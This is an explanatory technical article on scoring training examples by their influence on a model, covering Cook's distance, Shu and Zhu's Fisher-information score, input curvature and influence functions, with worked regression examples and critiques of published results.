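# Detecting outlying training examples by their influence on a neural network, and downweighting them for more robust training

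## What makes a training example outlying, and what influence measures

An outlying training example is one that is unlike most of the others in a model's training set, whether in its input, its label, or the way the two go together. Some are mistakes, and others are valid but rare. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers look for outlying examples by measuring influence, which is how much a model or its predictions would change if one example were changed, given less weight, or removed. They then usually downweight the flagged examples, training again with less weight on them in the hope of a more robust model.

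Training a model usually means searching for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) over n training examples. Each example z = (x, y) pairs an input x (say, a photograph) with a label y (say, "pier"), and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model does on that example. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

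The gradient of an example's loss is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the average gradient. Each of the n examples has the same weight in this average, 1/n, but the gradients differ a lot in size, so some examples contribute much more to the step than others. Multiplying an example's loss by 0.5 halves its contribution. Training settles where the contributions of all the examples cancel out.

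### Five kinds of outlying example

The most familiar kind of outlying example is a mislabelled one. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph of a suspension bridge was labelled "pier", and a photograph of a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper. These are test images, so the 12% is only a hint about the error rate in the training set. Real label errors tend to occur between similar classes, so people mistake a car for a truck more often than for a dog.

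An ambiguous example has a defensible label, but other labels would be defensible too. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the images had several valid labels. An image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone, and ordinary training penalises a model for putting probability on any of those.

A corrupted example has a faulty input. Noise or pixelation may have damaged the image, or the image may come from another source, as when a photograph of a dog appears in a set of handwritten digits.

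A poisoned example is one that an attacker has planted or altered to steer particular predictions. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) lists poison alongside labelling errors, measurement errors and samples from the tail of the distribution as sources of anomalous training data.

That tail contains the rare but legitimate examples, such as an unusual variety of an animal or an ordinary object from an odd angle. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) argues that such examples are valid, and that practitioners should not automatically remove them and may even need to collect more.

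Seedat and colleagues also formally distinguish mislabelled, corrupted and rare examples. Mislabelling changes the probability of a label given an input but not the distribution of inputs. Corruption produces inputs that have zero probability under the true distribution, while a rare legitimate input has a tiny but positive probability. The definitions are clear but hard to apply to an actual dataset, because an input that appears only once could be either corrupted or rare.

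The kinds also look alike to a trained model. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of a nevus, a benign mole. One is wrongly labelled "melanoma", and the other is correctly labelled but hard to learn. The model's uncertainty over the course of training could not, alone, reliably tell such cases apart. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that a set of 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among the images for which relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% were ambiguous, with a correct label but several labelled objects in the image. Only 11% were hard, meaning they were correctly labelled single-object images for which no classifier named anything actually present.

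### Residual, leverage and Cook's distance

A model's failure on an example is different from the example's influence on the model. Fitting a straight line to the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,0) illustrates the difference. Least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, fits the first four points exactly with a line of slope 1. Adding the fifth point changes the fitted line to y = 2.8 − 0.2x.

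| Point | Fitted value | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| (2,2) | 2.4 | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| (3,3) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| (4,4) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| (10,0) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.92 | 17.25 |

The residual is the observed value minus the fitted value. By this measure, (4,4) is the worst point in the set, with a squared error more than six times that of (10,0), even though (10,0) is the point that ruined the fit.

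Leverage explains how that can happen. It measures how far an example's input lies from the others. For a straight line fitted to n points, it equals 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the inputs. Here x̄ is 4 and the sum is 50, so the point at x = 10 has leverage 1/5 + 36/50 = 0.92. Leverage does not depend on y. It also equals how much the fitted value at a point rises when we raise that point's y by 1 and refit, which is 0.92 here. The line follows the point closely, so the residual stays small. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon treat a leverage of 2p/n as worrying, where p is the number of fitted parameters. That threshold is 0.8 for two parameters and five points.

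High leverage alone does no harm. A point at (10,10) would have the same 0.92 and would leave the slope at exactly 1. What matters is the combination, and Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a single number for it:

D = (t² / p) × h / (1 − h)

Here h is the leverage and t is the studentized residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error, s√(1 − h). In the example, the residual variance s² is 8/3. For (10,0), t² = 0.64 / (2.667 × 0.08) = 3 and h/(1 − h) = 11.5, so D = 17.25. For (4,4), t² = 1.875 and h/(1 − h) = 0.25, so D = 0.23.

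Cook's distance measures how far the fitted coefficients move when a point is deleted, on a scale set by the confidence region around the estimate. Deleting (10,0) moves them to the edge of roughly the 98% region. Deleting (4,4) moves them to the edge of about the 20% region, lowering the line by half a unit without changing its slope. The line fitted without (10,0) predicts 10 at x = 10, so its error there is 10, while the residual from the original fit was only 0.8.

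The same thing happens in real data. Cook applied the measure to a well-known set of US employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual, but 1951 and 1962 had the most effect on the fit. Cook notes that 1951, which had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage, was the first full year of the Korean War. Cook also gives four hypothetical points with equal distances, two mainly because of large residuals and two mainly because of high leverage, and recommends reporting the components along with the total.

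A neural network with enough parameters can fit unusual training examples closely enough to give them low loss, so sorting the training data by loss will miss some of the most influential examples.

### From regression to neural networks

The idea of influence slightly predates Cook's distance. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function of the whole data distribution and studied its first derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a given point. Cook's 1977 measure instead deleted one actual data point. Other measures followed, and Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, described a "bewilderingly large number" of them and argued that three, plus some plots, were enough. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*,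 moved from deletion to small changes in a case's weight or in other parts of the model, such as its explanatory variables. Cook thought Hampel's influence curve "more of a hindrance than a help" for this purpose. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted influence functions to neural networks, using gradients and second derivatives to estimate a training example's effect without retraining. Most people now use estimates because retraining a large network once per example takes far too much computation.

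### Three questions that share a name

Along the way the word "influence" came to cover three different experiments on a training example:

- Change its input slightly and keep the trained model fixed. How much does the model's output or loss move?
- Change its weight, perhaps to zero, and refit. How much does the model change?
- Change its input and refit. How much does the model change?

These can rank the same examples in different orders. The five-point regression gives an answer to each:

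| Experiment | (4,4) | (10,0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move x slightly, keep the line fixed | squared error changes by 0.8 per unit of x | squared error changes by 0.32 per unit of x |
| Delete the point, refit | slope stays at −0.2 | slope becomes 1 |
| Raise x by 1, refit | slope becomes −0.16 | slope becomes −0.19 |

Only deletion singles out (10,0). With the line held fixed, the sound point looks more sensitive, because the line has already shifted to fit (10,0). A neural network may behave differently, since an odd input may well lie in a region where the network's output changes steeply. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be checked by experiment.

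*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) proposes a measure for detecting outliers that fits the fixed-model experiment. It measures how sharply a trained network's loss can respond to a tiny perturbation, without refitting the network. The paper cites Cook's local influence as an ancestor of this measure. Koh and Liang give separate formulas for the two refitting experiments, one for changing an example's weight and one for changing its input. Scores built from gradients alone also estimate the effect of reweighting, usually with cruder approximations. Two scores called "influence" can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

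Slightly changing an example's weight can have a very different effect from deleting it. Cook's 1986 paper shows two cases with identical deletion effects, one of which responds far more strongly to a modest change in weight. In the five-point example, halving the weight of (10,0) only moves the slope from −0.2 to −0.11, and even at a tenth of its weight the slope is 0.30, well short of the 1 that deletion gives. Extrapolating from a tiny change in weight predicts that deletion raises the slope by about 0.1, when it actually rises by 1.2. Mildly downweighting a high-leverage example may therefore achieve very little. Several outliers close together can also hide one another from any method that deletes one example at a time.

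### What "robust" means

"Robust" has a similar problem. In statistics it traditionally means that a few bad data points can't ruin the estimate. Least squares isn't robust in this sense, because a single bad point can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing (10,0) with (10,−1000), for example, changes the slope to −120. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe one fix, minimising the median squared error instead of the mean, which lets the estimate withstand contamination of up to half the data.

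In machine learning, "robust" more often describes a model's behavior at test time. A model is robust in this sense if small changes to an input, including those an attacker chose, don't change its prediction. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) attributes the differing definitions to different ideas of what the word should capture, and distinguishes small adversarial changes from larger shifts in the data.

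In the remaining sense, a robust model does about as well on rare subpopulations as on common ones. Subpopulations are groups of similar cases within a class. A natural measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) mainly uses a smoother measure that averages accuracy over the groups, and finds that the two measures rose together in its experiments.

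Improving one kind of robustness can weaken another. Adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs to the training data to make predictions stable, tends to widen the accuracy gaps between classes, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025). Resisting bad data conflicts more directly with serving rare groups, because both depend on spotting unusual examples. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Kaya (2025) found that methods that find and amplify minority examples without group labels also amplified poisoned ones, in one case raising an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. A defence that removed suspected poison also removed minority examples, and group robustness fell from 55% to 41%.

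The same choice arises in the five-point example. Deleting (10,0) gives a better line if the point is a recording error. If it's a true reading from a region that the data barely covers, the line fitted without it is off by 10 there. The residuals and leverages are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them. In a paper motivated by adversarial examples, Shu and Zhu suggest that downweighting outliers may give a network "increased robustness". This means stability at test time, which cleaner training data doesn't automatically provide.

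## Scoring an example by perturbing its input

Shu and Zhu's local influence measure, FI, scores one example on one trained network with its parameters fixed. The score is the largest ratio of squared change in the loss to squared change in the output probabilities that a tiny perturbation of the input can cause. Dividing by the change in the outputs makes the score independent of the input's units. It also removes most of the information about how sensitive the network is to the input, so for an ordinary image classifier FI is the loss in another form.

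### Building the score

An image x consists of p numbers, and the network gives each of K classes y a probability P(y). For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, p is 3,072 and K is 10. A perturbation adds a small vector ω to x.

Let t be the example's label in the dataset. (The paper calls it the true label, though it may be wrong.) Let g be the gradient of the loss −log P(t) with respect to the input. The perturbation then changes the loss by about g·ω. Its effect on all the output probabilities together depends on a p × p matrix:

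G = Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) ∇log P(y)ᵀ, summed over the classes y

Statisticians call this the Fisher information matrix of the input. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the same matrix to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They showed that ½ωᵀGω approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the perturbation, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. So ωᵀGω works as a squared distance between outputs, and FI is the ratio in the worst direction:

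FI = max over ω of (g·ω)² / (ωᵀGω) = g G† gᵀ

G is a sum of K terms, so its rank is at most K and it has no ordinary inverse. To first order, the outputs respond to at most ten independent directions of change in the 3,072-number image, and not to directions perpendicular to those. The pseudoinverse G† inverts G along the directions that affect the outputs and maps the perpendicular ones to zero.

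Shu and Zhu avoid computing G directly because it has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR10 image, and far more if the perturbation applies to the network's parameters. They instead form the p × K matrix L, whose columns are √P(y) ∇log P(y), so that G = LLᵀ. For CIFAR10, L has 30,720 entries. A singular value decomposition of L gives the perturbation directions U that change the outputs and the squared singular values Λ, and FI is the squared length of g U Λ^(−1/2). Most of the computation is one backward pass through the network per class, or ten per image here. Computing the loss takes a single forward pass.

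Suppose a classifier has two classes and one input x, with P(t) = 0.9, and the log-odds of the label t rise by 2 per unit of x. The gradient of log P(y) is 0.2 for the label and −1.8 for the other class, so g = −0.2, G = 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36, and FI = 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. If the log-odds rise by 20 per unit of x instead, with P(t) still 0.9, g becomes −2 and G becomes 36, but FI is still 0.11.

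### Invariance to rescaling

Shu and Zhu prove that FI stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the perturbation's coordinates, because the same factors appear in the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

Shu and Zhu compare their score with the Jacobian norm, which is the length of g in ordinary pixel units. Unlike their score, the Jacobian norm depends on the units, so storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides it by 255. This doesn't change the ranking of the images if all of them are rescaled the same way. The units matter more when the perturbation covers quantities on different scales, such as the weights of two different layers, or the image and the parameters at once. Most of Shu and Zhu's examples are of this sort, and their score's invariance is an advantage for comparing layers.

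This invariance is a drawback when ranking training images. The steepness of the network around an image depends on distances in input space, so a score that doesn't change under any smooth stretching of that space can't measure steepness. For example, the two-class classifier above got the same score after becoming ten times as sensitive.

### What the score reduces to

Shu and Zhu don't simplify their closed form further, but a few lines of algebra are enough. The gradient g is column t of L divided by −√P(t). Substituting this into g G† gᵀ gives

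FI = Π(t,t) / P(t)

where Π = Lᵀ(LLᵀ)†L is the K × K matrix that projects onto the row space of L.

The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero: Σ P(y) ∇log P(y) = Σ ∇P(y) = 0. In terms of L, this means that L sends the vector with entries √P(y) to zero. That vector has length one, and every row of L is orthogonal to it. The largest possible Π is therefore the projection onto everything orthogonal to this vector, whose (t,t) entry is 1 − P(t). Hence

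FI ≤ (1 − P(t)) / P(t)

Equality holds when the rows of L span all K − 1 remaining dimensions, meaning that small changes to the input can move the output probabilities in every possible direction. With ten classes this takes nine dimensions, and a whole image has hundreds or thousands. Since the loss is −log P(t), the right-hand side equals exp(loss) − 1, so with ten classes FI ranks whole images exactly as the loss does.

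Intuitively, this is because the loss depends on the input only through the output probabilities. If we measure a perturbation by how far it moves those probabilities, the maximum rate at which −log P(t) can change depends only on their current values. The network matters only if it restricts how the probabilities can move.

In the two-class case P(t) = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give scores of 0.11, 1 and 9, whatever the slope.

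If the network has memorised a mislabelled image, P(t) is close to 1 and FI is close to 0. At P(t) = 0.999, FI is 0.001, the same as for a typical image that the network fits equally well. Like sorting by loss, FI therefore finds only the training examples that the network has failed to fit.

### Checking the formula against the published numbers

The published version of Shu and Zhu's paper reports the FI and the network's probability for two test images. Each FI is for the most sensitive single pixel, so the formula gives only an upper limit. For a handwritten 8 with a probability of 50.75%, the limit is 0.4925/0.5075 = 0.970 and the reported FI is 0.968. For a truck with a probability of 50.0%, the limit is 1.00 and the reported FI is 0.988.

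These pixels are from a demonstration of one-pixel attacks, in which changing the chosen pixel changed the network's prediction from 8 to 3 and from truck to ship. The paper describes both images as predicted "with a high probability" and also having a large FI, which contradicts the formula, because an FI above 1 requires P(t) below one half. Both images were almost on the boundary between two classes.

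Other numbers fit as well:

- In one experiment Shu and Zhu used the predicted label in place of the dataset's label. With ten classes the predicted label has a probability of at least 0.1, so FI can't exceed 9. The largest value reported for CIFAR10 is 3.579.
- With the dataset's label there is no such limit, and there several CIFAR10 images score over 10. That implies P(t) below 0.091.
- Perturbing all of the network's parameters should give exactly the same scores as perturbing the image, since the parameters also supply the nine dimensions. The paper reports "quite similar" patterns for the two.

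This doesn't prove that the whole-image scores are exactly at the limit, but it is what one would expect if they were. Shu and Zhu compare two widely used image networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and prefer DenseNet121 on CIFAR10, partly because its FI values are smaller. But if FI is exp(loss) − 1, smaller values mean that the network is more confident, not necessarily that it is less sensitive to changes in the image.

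### Where the reduction fails

A single grey pixel has one dimension, too few to reach the limit when there are ten classes. FI is then the squared change in log P(t) divided by the probability-weighted average of the squared change in log P(y) over all classes, so the overall strength of the pixel's effect still cancels. When two classes have almost all the probability for an image, any pixel that mainly shifts the odds between them scores close to the limit, however small the shift.

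Shu and Zhu also score square patches around each pixel. On MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, a 3 × 3 patch already has nine dimensions, so in exact arithmetic its score could reach that of the whole image. They report that the vulnerable areas expand as the patches grow, but some of that expansion is probably just the score approaching the whole-image value.

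The equality can also fail when there are very many classes. If the network's last hidden layer has fewer than K − 1 units, the input can't move the outputs in every direction, and FI can fall below exp(loss) − 1 by an amount that depends on the network. Language models normally have fewer than K − 1 units in this layer, with a few thousand units for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more.

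The last problem is that rounding can hide badly misclassified images, the ones we most want to catch. When P(t) is extremely small, the column of L for the label is tiny, and software may treat its singular value as zero. The calculation then drops the direction that made the score large, so the image can get an ordinary score. Ranking by the loss avoids this.

### The outlier experiments

Shu and Zhu trained ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on CIFAR10 and MNIST without data augmentation, holding out 10% of the training images for validation. The networks fitted nearly all the training images. On CIFAR10, training accuracy was 99.78% for ResNet50 and 99.87% for DenseNet121, and test accuracy was 88.70% and 91.16%. On MNIST, DenseNet121's training accuracy was 99.998%, or about one error in 54,000 images.

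They then computed FI for every training image and displayed the five with the highest scores for each pairing of network and dataset. They found most of these 20 images hard for a person to recognise, especially the MNIST ones. Inspecting the highest-scoring images shows that the score finds odd ones, but not how many it misses.

In a second experiment, Shu and Zhu made 3,000 known outliers. Each combined two overlapping MNIST digits from different classes, with the digits shifted by up to 4 pixels in each direction and one of the two classes picked at random as the label. They put 2,700 outliers in the training set and 300 in the validation set, then trained the existing networks for 50 more epochs (passes through the data). They treated all 54,000 original training images as clean and compared FI with the Jacobian norm.

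The two scores had almost identical receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of outliers caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged. FI did better on precision-recall curves, which plot precision, the share of flagged images that are outliers, against the share of outliers caught. The results can differ because there are 20 clean images for every outlier, so flagging a slightly larger share of the clean images lowers precision a lot. If a score catches 90% of the outliers (2,430 images) and flags 0.5% of the clean images (270), its precision is 90%. If it flags 2% of the clean images (1,080), its precision is 69%. These two cases would be hard to tell apart on an ROC curve, so precision-recall is the better comparison here.

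The comparison doesn't include the loss as a baseline. The algebra implies that FI ranks images in the same order as the loss, which takes only one forward pass per image to compute. The experiment therefore suggests that ranking by loss beats ranking by gradient length on this task. That is useful to know, but it is weak support for the geometry behind the measure.

The networks had also memorised a lot by the time the examples were scored. Adding the outliers lowered training accuracy by at most 0.38 percentage points, so the networks misclassified at most about 290 of the 56,700 training images. If that accuracy counts the outliers, the networks had fitted at least 2,400 of the 2,700 to their randomly chosen labels. Detection must have relied mostly on the networks being a little less confident on the overlapping digits than on the clean ones. The paper doesn't report how the scores change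 with longer training, which should shrink this difference in confidence.

The outliers made up almost 5% of the training set but lowered test accuracy by at most 0.11 points, so removing them could hardly have improved it. Shu and Zhu suggest that downweighting outliers "may be used" for robustness, but they report no training run that tests this.

### Scores that ignore the label

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) originally defined the Jacobian norm slightly differently. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, they combined the gradients of all the class probabilities with respect to the input into one number, which needs no label. Across thousands of fully connected networks, lower norms were associated with better performance on new data. They also found that the norm can help predict performance at individual test points.

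Zhao and colleagues' score, the largest eigenvalue of G, also doesn't use labels. It measures how far the outputs can move per unit of change in the input. FI divides by G, whereas this score grows with G. The table compares the scores for the two-class classifier with a slope of 1.

| P(t) | Loss | FI | Length of loss gradient | Novak's Jacobian norm | Largest eigenvalue of G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
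| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A slope of 10 would multiply the two norms by 10 and the eigenvalue by 100 but leave the loss and FI unchanged, so these three scores respond to steepness. However, the label-free ones give the same score to an example that the network confidently gets wrong (the last row) and one that it confidently gets right (the second row). They find examples near a decision boundary, which may have nothing wrong with them.

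Text classifiers behave the same way. Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry matters*, computed the largest eigenvalue of G for 1,000 Yelp reviews and tried to flip each prediction by substituting similar words. The eigenvalue correlated loosely with the success rate, at 0.30 to 0.38 depending on the classifier. High-scoring film reviews tended to mix praise and criticism, though such reviews are good training examples. In one of them, replacing Kirsten Dunst's name with another actor's flipped the prediction.

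Related scores use the Fisher information of the network's parameters instead of the input's. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) uses them to detect attacks, and *Detecting unusual input to neural networks* (2020) uses them to detect new inputs that differ from the training data. In an example from the 2020 paper, the network's error probability was misleading while the Fisher score was close to its maximum. Both papers deal with inputs that arrive after training. Training examples are a harder case, because the network has already adapted to them. Novak and colleagues found that trained networks are much more stable near their training data than away from it.

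### Language and vision-language models

Most follow-up work on FI has used it for purposes other than screening training data. Shu and Zhu used it to develop a method for generating adversarial images. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), including Zhu, applied it to language models and to vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

Choosing the next token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as classes. Dai and colleagues keep only the classes that matter for the task, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. They use the predicted answer in place of a dataset label, and for longer outputs they average the score over successive tokens.

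FI can also be used to locate sensitive parts of the input and the model. In the vision-language model Qwen-VL, masking the ten image patches with the highest FI reduced accuracy on action-recognition questions from 0.81 to 0.32, compared with 0.66 when patches were selected by Jacobian norm. Masking by FI caused the largest drop in four of the five question categories shown, and masking by Jacobian norm caused a slightly larger drop in the fifth. In the language model Qwen2, setting the 1% of parameters with the highest FI to zero could push accuracy on geography questions below the 25% expected from guessing, while removing 5% at random made little difference.

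They also tried protecting high-FI parameters when merging a model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in medicine. Mean accuracy rose slightly, from 0.524 to 0.533 with simple averaging and from 0.581 to 0.595 with the best variant, but fell from 0.587 to 0.586 with another merging method.

One published figure shows pixel scores of up to 4.9 for a question on which the model gave its answer a probability of 0.72, but under the formula FI can't exceed 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 at that probability. Either the map uses a different scale or the calculation departs from the definition, for instance by using probabilities that don't sum to one over the four letters. This doesn't affect the masking results, which depend only on the order of the patches.

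All of these perturbations happen after training, and Dai and colleagues leave the training stage to future work. They don't score or downweight training examples.

### Curvature, averaged over training

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, also perturb training inputs, but they score each image by how fast the gradient of the loss changes around it. They randomly raise or lower every pixel by 0.001 and measure how much the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes. They repeat this for ten random patterns, average the squared changes, and then average the result over all training epochs.

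The second average, over epochs, deals with memorisation. On CIFAR100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, and then fell. Garg and colleagues explain this with a small two-dimensional example. Early in training, the network moves its decision boundary to put every point on the correct side. After that, it lowers the loss mainly by becoming more confident, so its output probabilities saturate and small perturbations no longer have much effect. The same saturation drives FI to zero. Averaging over epochs includes the curvature from the period when the network was still changing its boundary to fit the example.

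A ReLU network is linear within small regions of input space. Within one region, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input equals G, whatever the label. Garg and colleagues' score at a single epoch is therefore approximately the sum of the squared eigenvalues of G. The label affects the score only indirectly, because fitting a wrong label forces the network to put a boundary close to the image.

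Garg and colleagues tested the score by randomly mislabelling 1% to 10% of the training images and deliberately overfitting the network. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

| Dataset and share mislabelled | One minus confidence | Confident Learning | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
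| MNIST, 1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10, 1% | 84.2% | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR10, 10% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR100, 1% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR100, 10% | 83.4% | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Confident Learning uses cross-validation, so the prediction for each image comes from a network that didn't train on it. The first column is the most informative about FI because, when a network fits every label, its confidence is P(t), and ranking by one minus confidence gives the same order as FI would at the same epoch. This suggests FI would do very well on MNIST, the dataset Shu and Zhu used for their simulated outliers, and noticeably worse on CIFAR10. Curvature's advantage shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, and at 10% Confident Learning is slightly ahead on both CIFAR datasets. Garg and colleagues don't claim that curvature is the best way to find label errors.

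The images with the highest curvature are a mixture. When the network trained on CIFAR100 without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), 36 of the top 60 were duplicates that appeared in the training set under two different labels. On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 were such duplicates. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, the top images also included unusual handbags, as well as dark, low-contrast clothes, which Garg and colleagues regard as a bias of that dataset.

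Curvature scores also agree well with memorisation scores, which measure how much more likely a network is to get an example right when that example was in its training set. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means identical up to scale, was 0.82 on CIFAR100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Computing curvature took one training run, compared with thousands for the memorisation scores. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves an upper bound on memorisation in terms of curvature and a measure of the training procedure's privacy. The bound limits how strongly a network can have memorised a low-curvature example, but a high-curvature example needn't be memorised at all.

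The most recent extension is to diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a model starts to memorise at the training step where the curvature on validation images separates from the curvature on training images. Curvature is less useful for individual images, because it doesn't reflect how many copies of an image the model produces. For that, the paper instead uses the change in the loss on an image when that image is removed from the training set.

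## Scoring an example by changing its weight in training

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less during training. Unlike FI, it combines the example's gradient with the curvature of the whole training loss, so it also depends on the other training examples.

### Deriving the formula

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to one example z, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum shifts to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient must again be zero:

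∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to the parameters. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. The gradient of L also changes a little as the parameters shift, but multiplying that change by ε makes it negligible. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore

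dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest, so extra weight on z moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes this change larger along directions where the training loss is nearly flat, because moving in those directions barely raises the loss on the other examples.

Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so the formula predicts that the parameters move by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, the effect of extra weight on the loss at another point z′ is

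−∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that more weight on z makes the model worse at z′, and a negative value means that it helps.

The derivation assumes that R is smooth and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum and H has an inverse. Linear regression normally meets these conditions, but the formula still badly underestimates the effect of deleting (10,0) in the five-point example. For least squares, the predicted change equals the true change times 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. This factor is only 0.08 for (10,0), compared with 0.80 for (4,4). Leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of parameters, so with thousands of examples and few parameters, nearly all of them are tiny and the formula is accurate. However, it is least accurate for high-leverage examples, which are the ones we most want to catch.

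### Changing the input instead of the weight

Koh and Liang model a change to a training input by moving a small weight ε from the original example z to an altered copy z_δ, whose input is x + δ. This moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹(∇L(z_δ, θ̂) − ∇L(z, θ̂)), and setting ε to 1/n replaces the example completely. The change δ doesn't have to be small, so the same formula covers a different word or a different label.

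If δ is small, the difference between the two gradients is approximately ∇ₓ∇_θL(z, θ̂) δ. This mixed derivative records how the gradient with respect to the parameters changes as each input feature changes. The effect on the loss at z′ per unit of change in each feature is then

−(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θL(z, θ̂)

In the five-point example, this formula predicts a slope of −0.160 after raising x by 1 at (4,4) and −0.192 after doing the same at (10,0). Refitting gives −0.157 and −0.191. The estimate is much more accurate here than for deletion because moving x by 1 is a small change even for a high-leverage point.

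### Self-influence

We can score an example without choosing a test point by setting z′ equal to z. The size of the result, divided by n, estimates how much the loss on z would rise if we deleted z and refitted the model. This is the example's self-influence.

For linear regression with squared error, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), a paper on privacy attacks, derives a self-influence of 2e²h, where e is the residual and h is the leverage. The table compares this value with the actual rise in each point's squared error.

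| Point | Squared residual | Leverage | Self-influence | Actual rise after deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | 2.56 | 0.38 | 1.95 | 4.10 |
| (2,2) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| (3,3) | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| (4,4) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 2.25 |
| (10,0) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 99.36 |

The points (3,3) and (10,0) have the same loss, but their self-influence differs by a factor of four. Self-influence still ranks (10,0) only third, though deleting that point has by far the largest effect. The same paper gives a version of self-influence that leaves the example out of the Hessian, which replaces h with h/(1 − h). This raises the score of (10,0) to 14.7, while the next highest point scores 3.1.

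Logistic regression works in a similar way. If P is the probability that the model gives to the label, the gradient of the loss is (1 − P)x up to sign, and so the size of the influence of an example on itself is

(1 − P)² × xᵀH⁻¹x

The first factor is the squared prediction error, which corresponds to the squared residual. The second is large when x points in a direction that few other examples cover, so it corresponds to leverage. H is the average of P(1 − P)xxᵀ over the training set, plus a constant on the diagonal if training penalises large parameters.

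Statisticians define leverage in logistic regression as h = P(1 − P) xᵀH⁻¹x / n. With that definition, self-influence becomes

((1 − P)/P) × h

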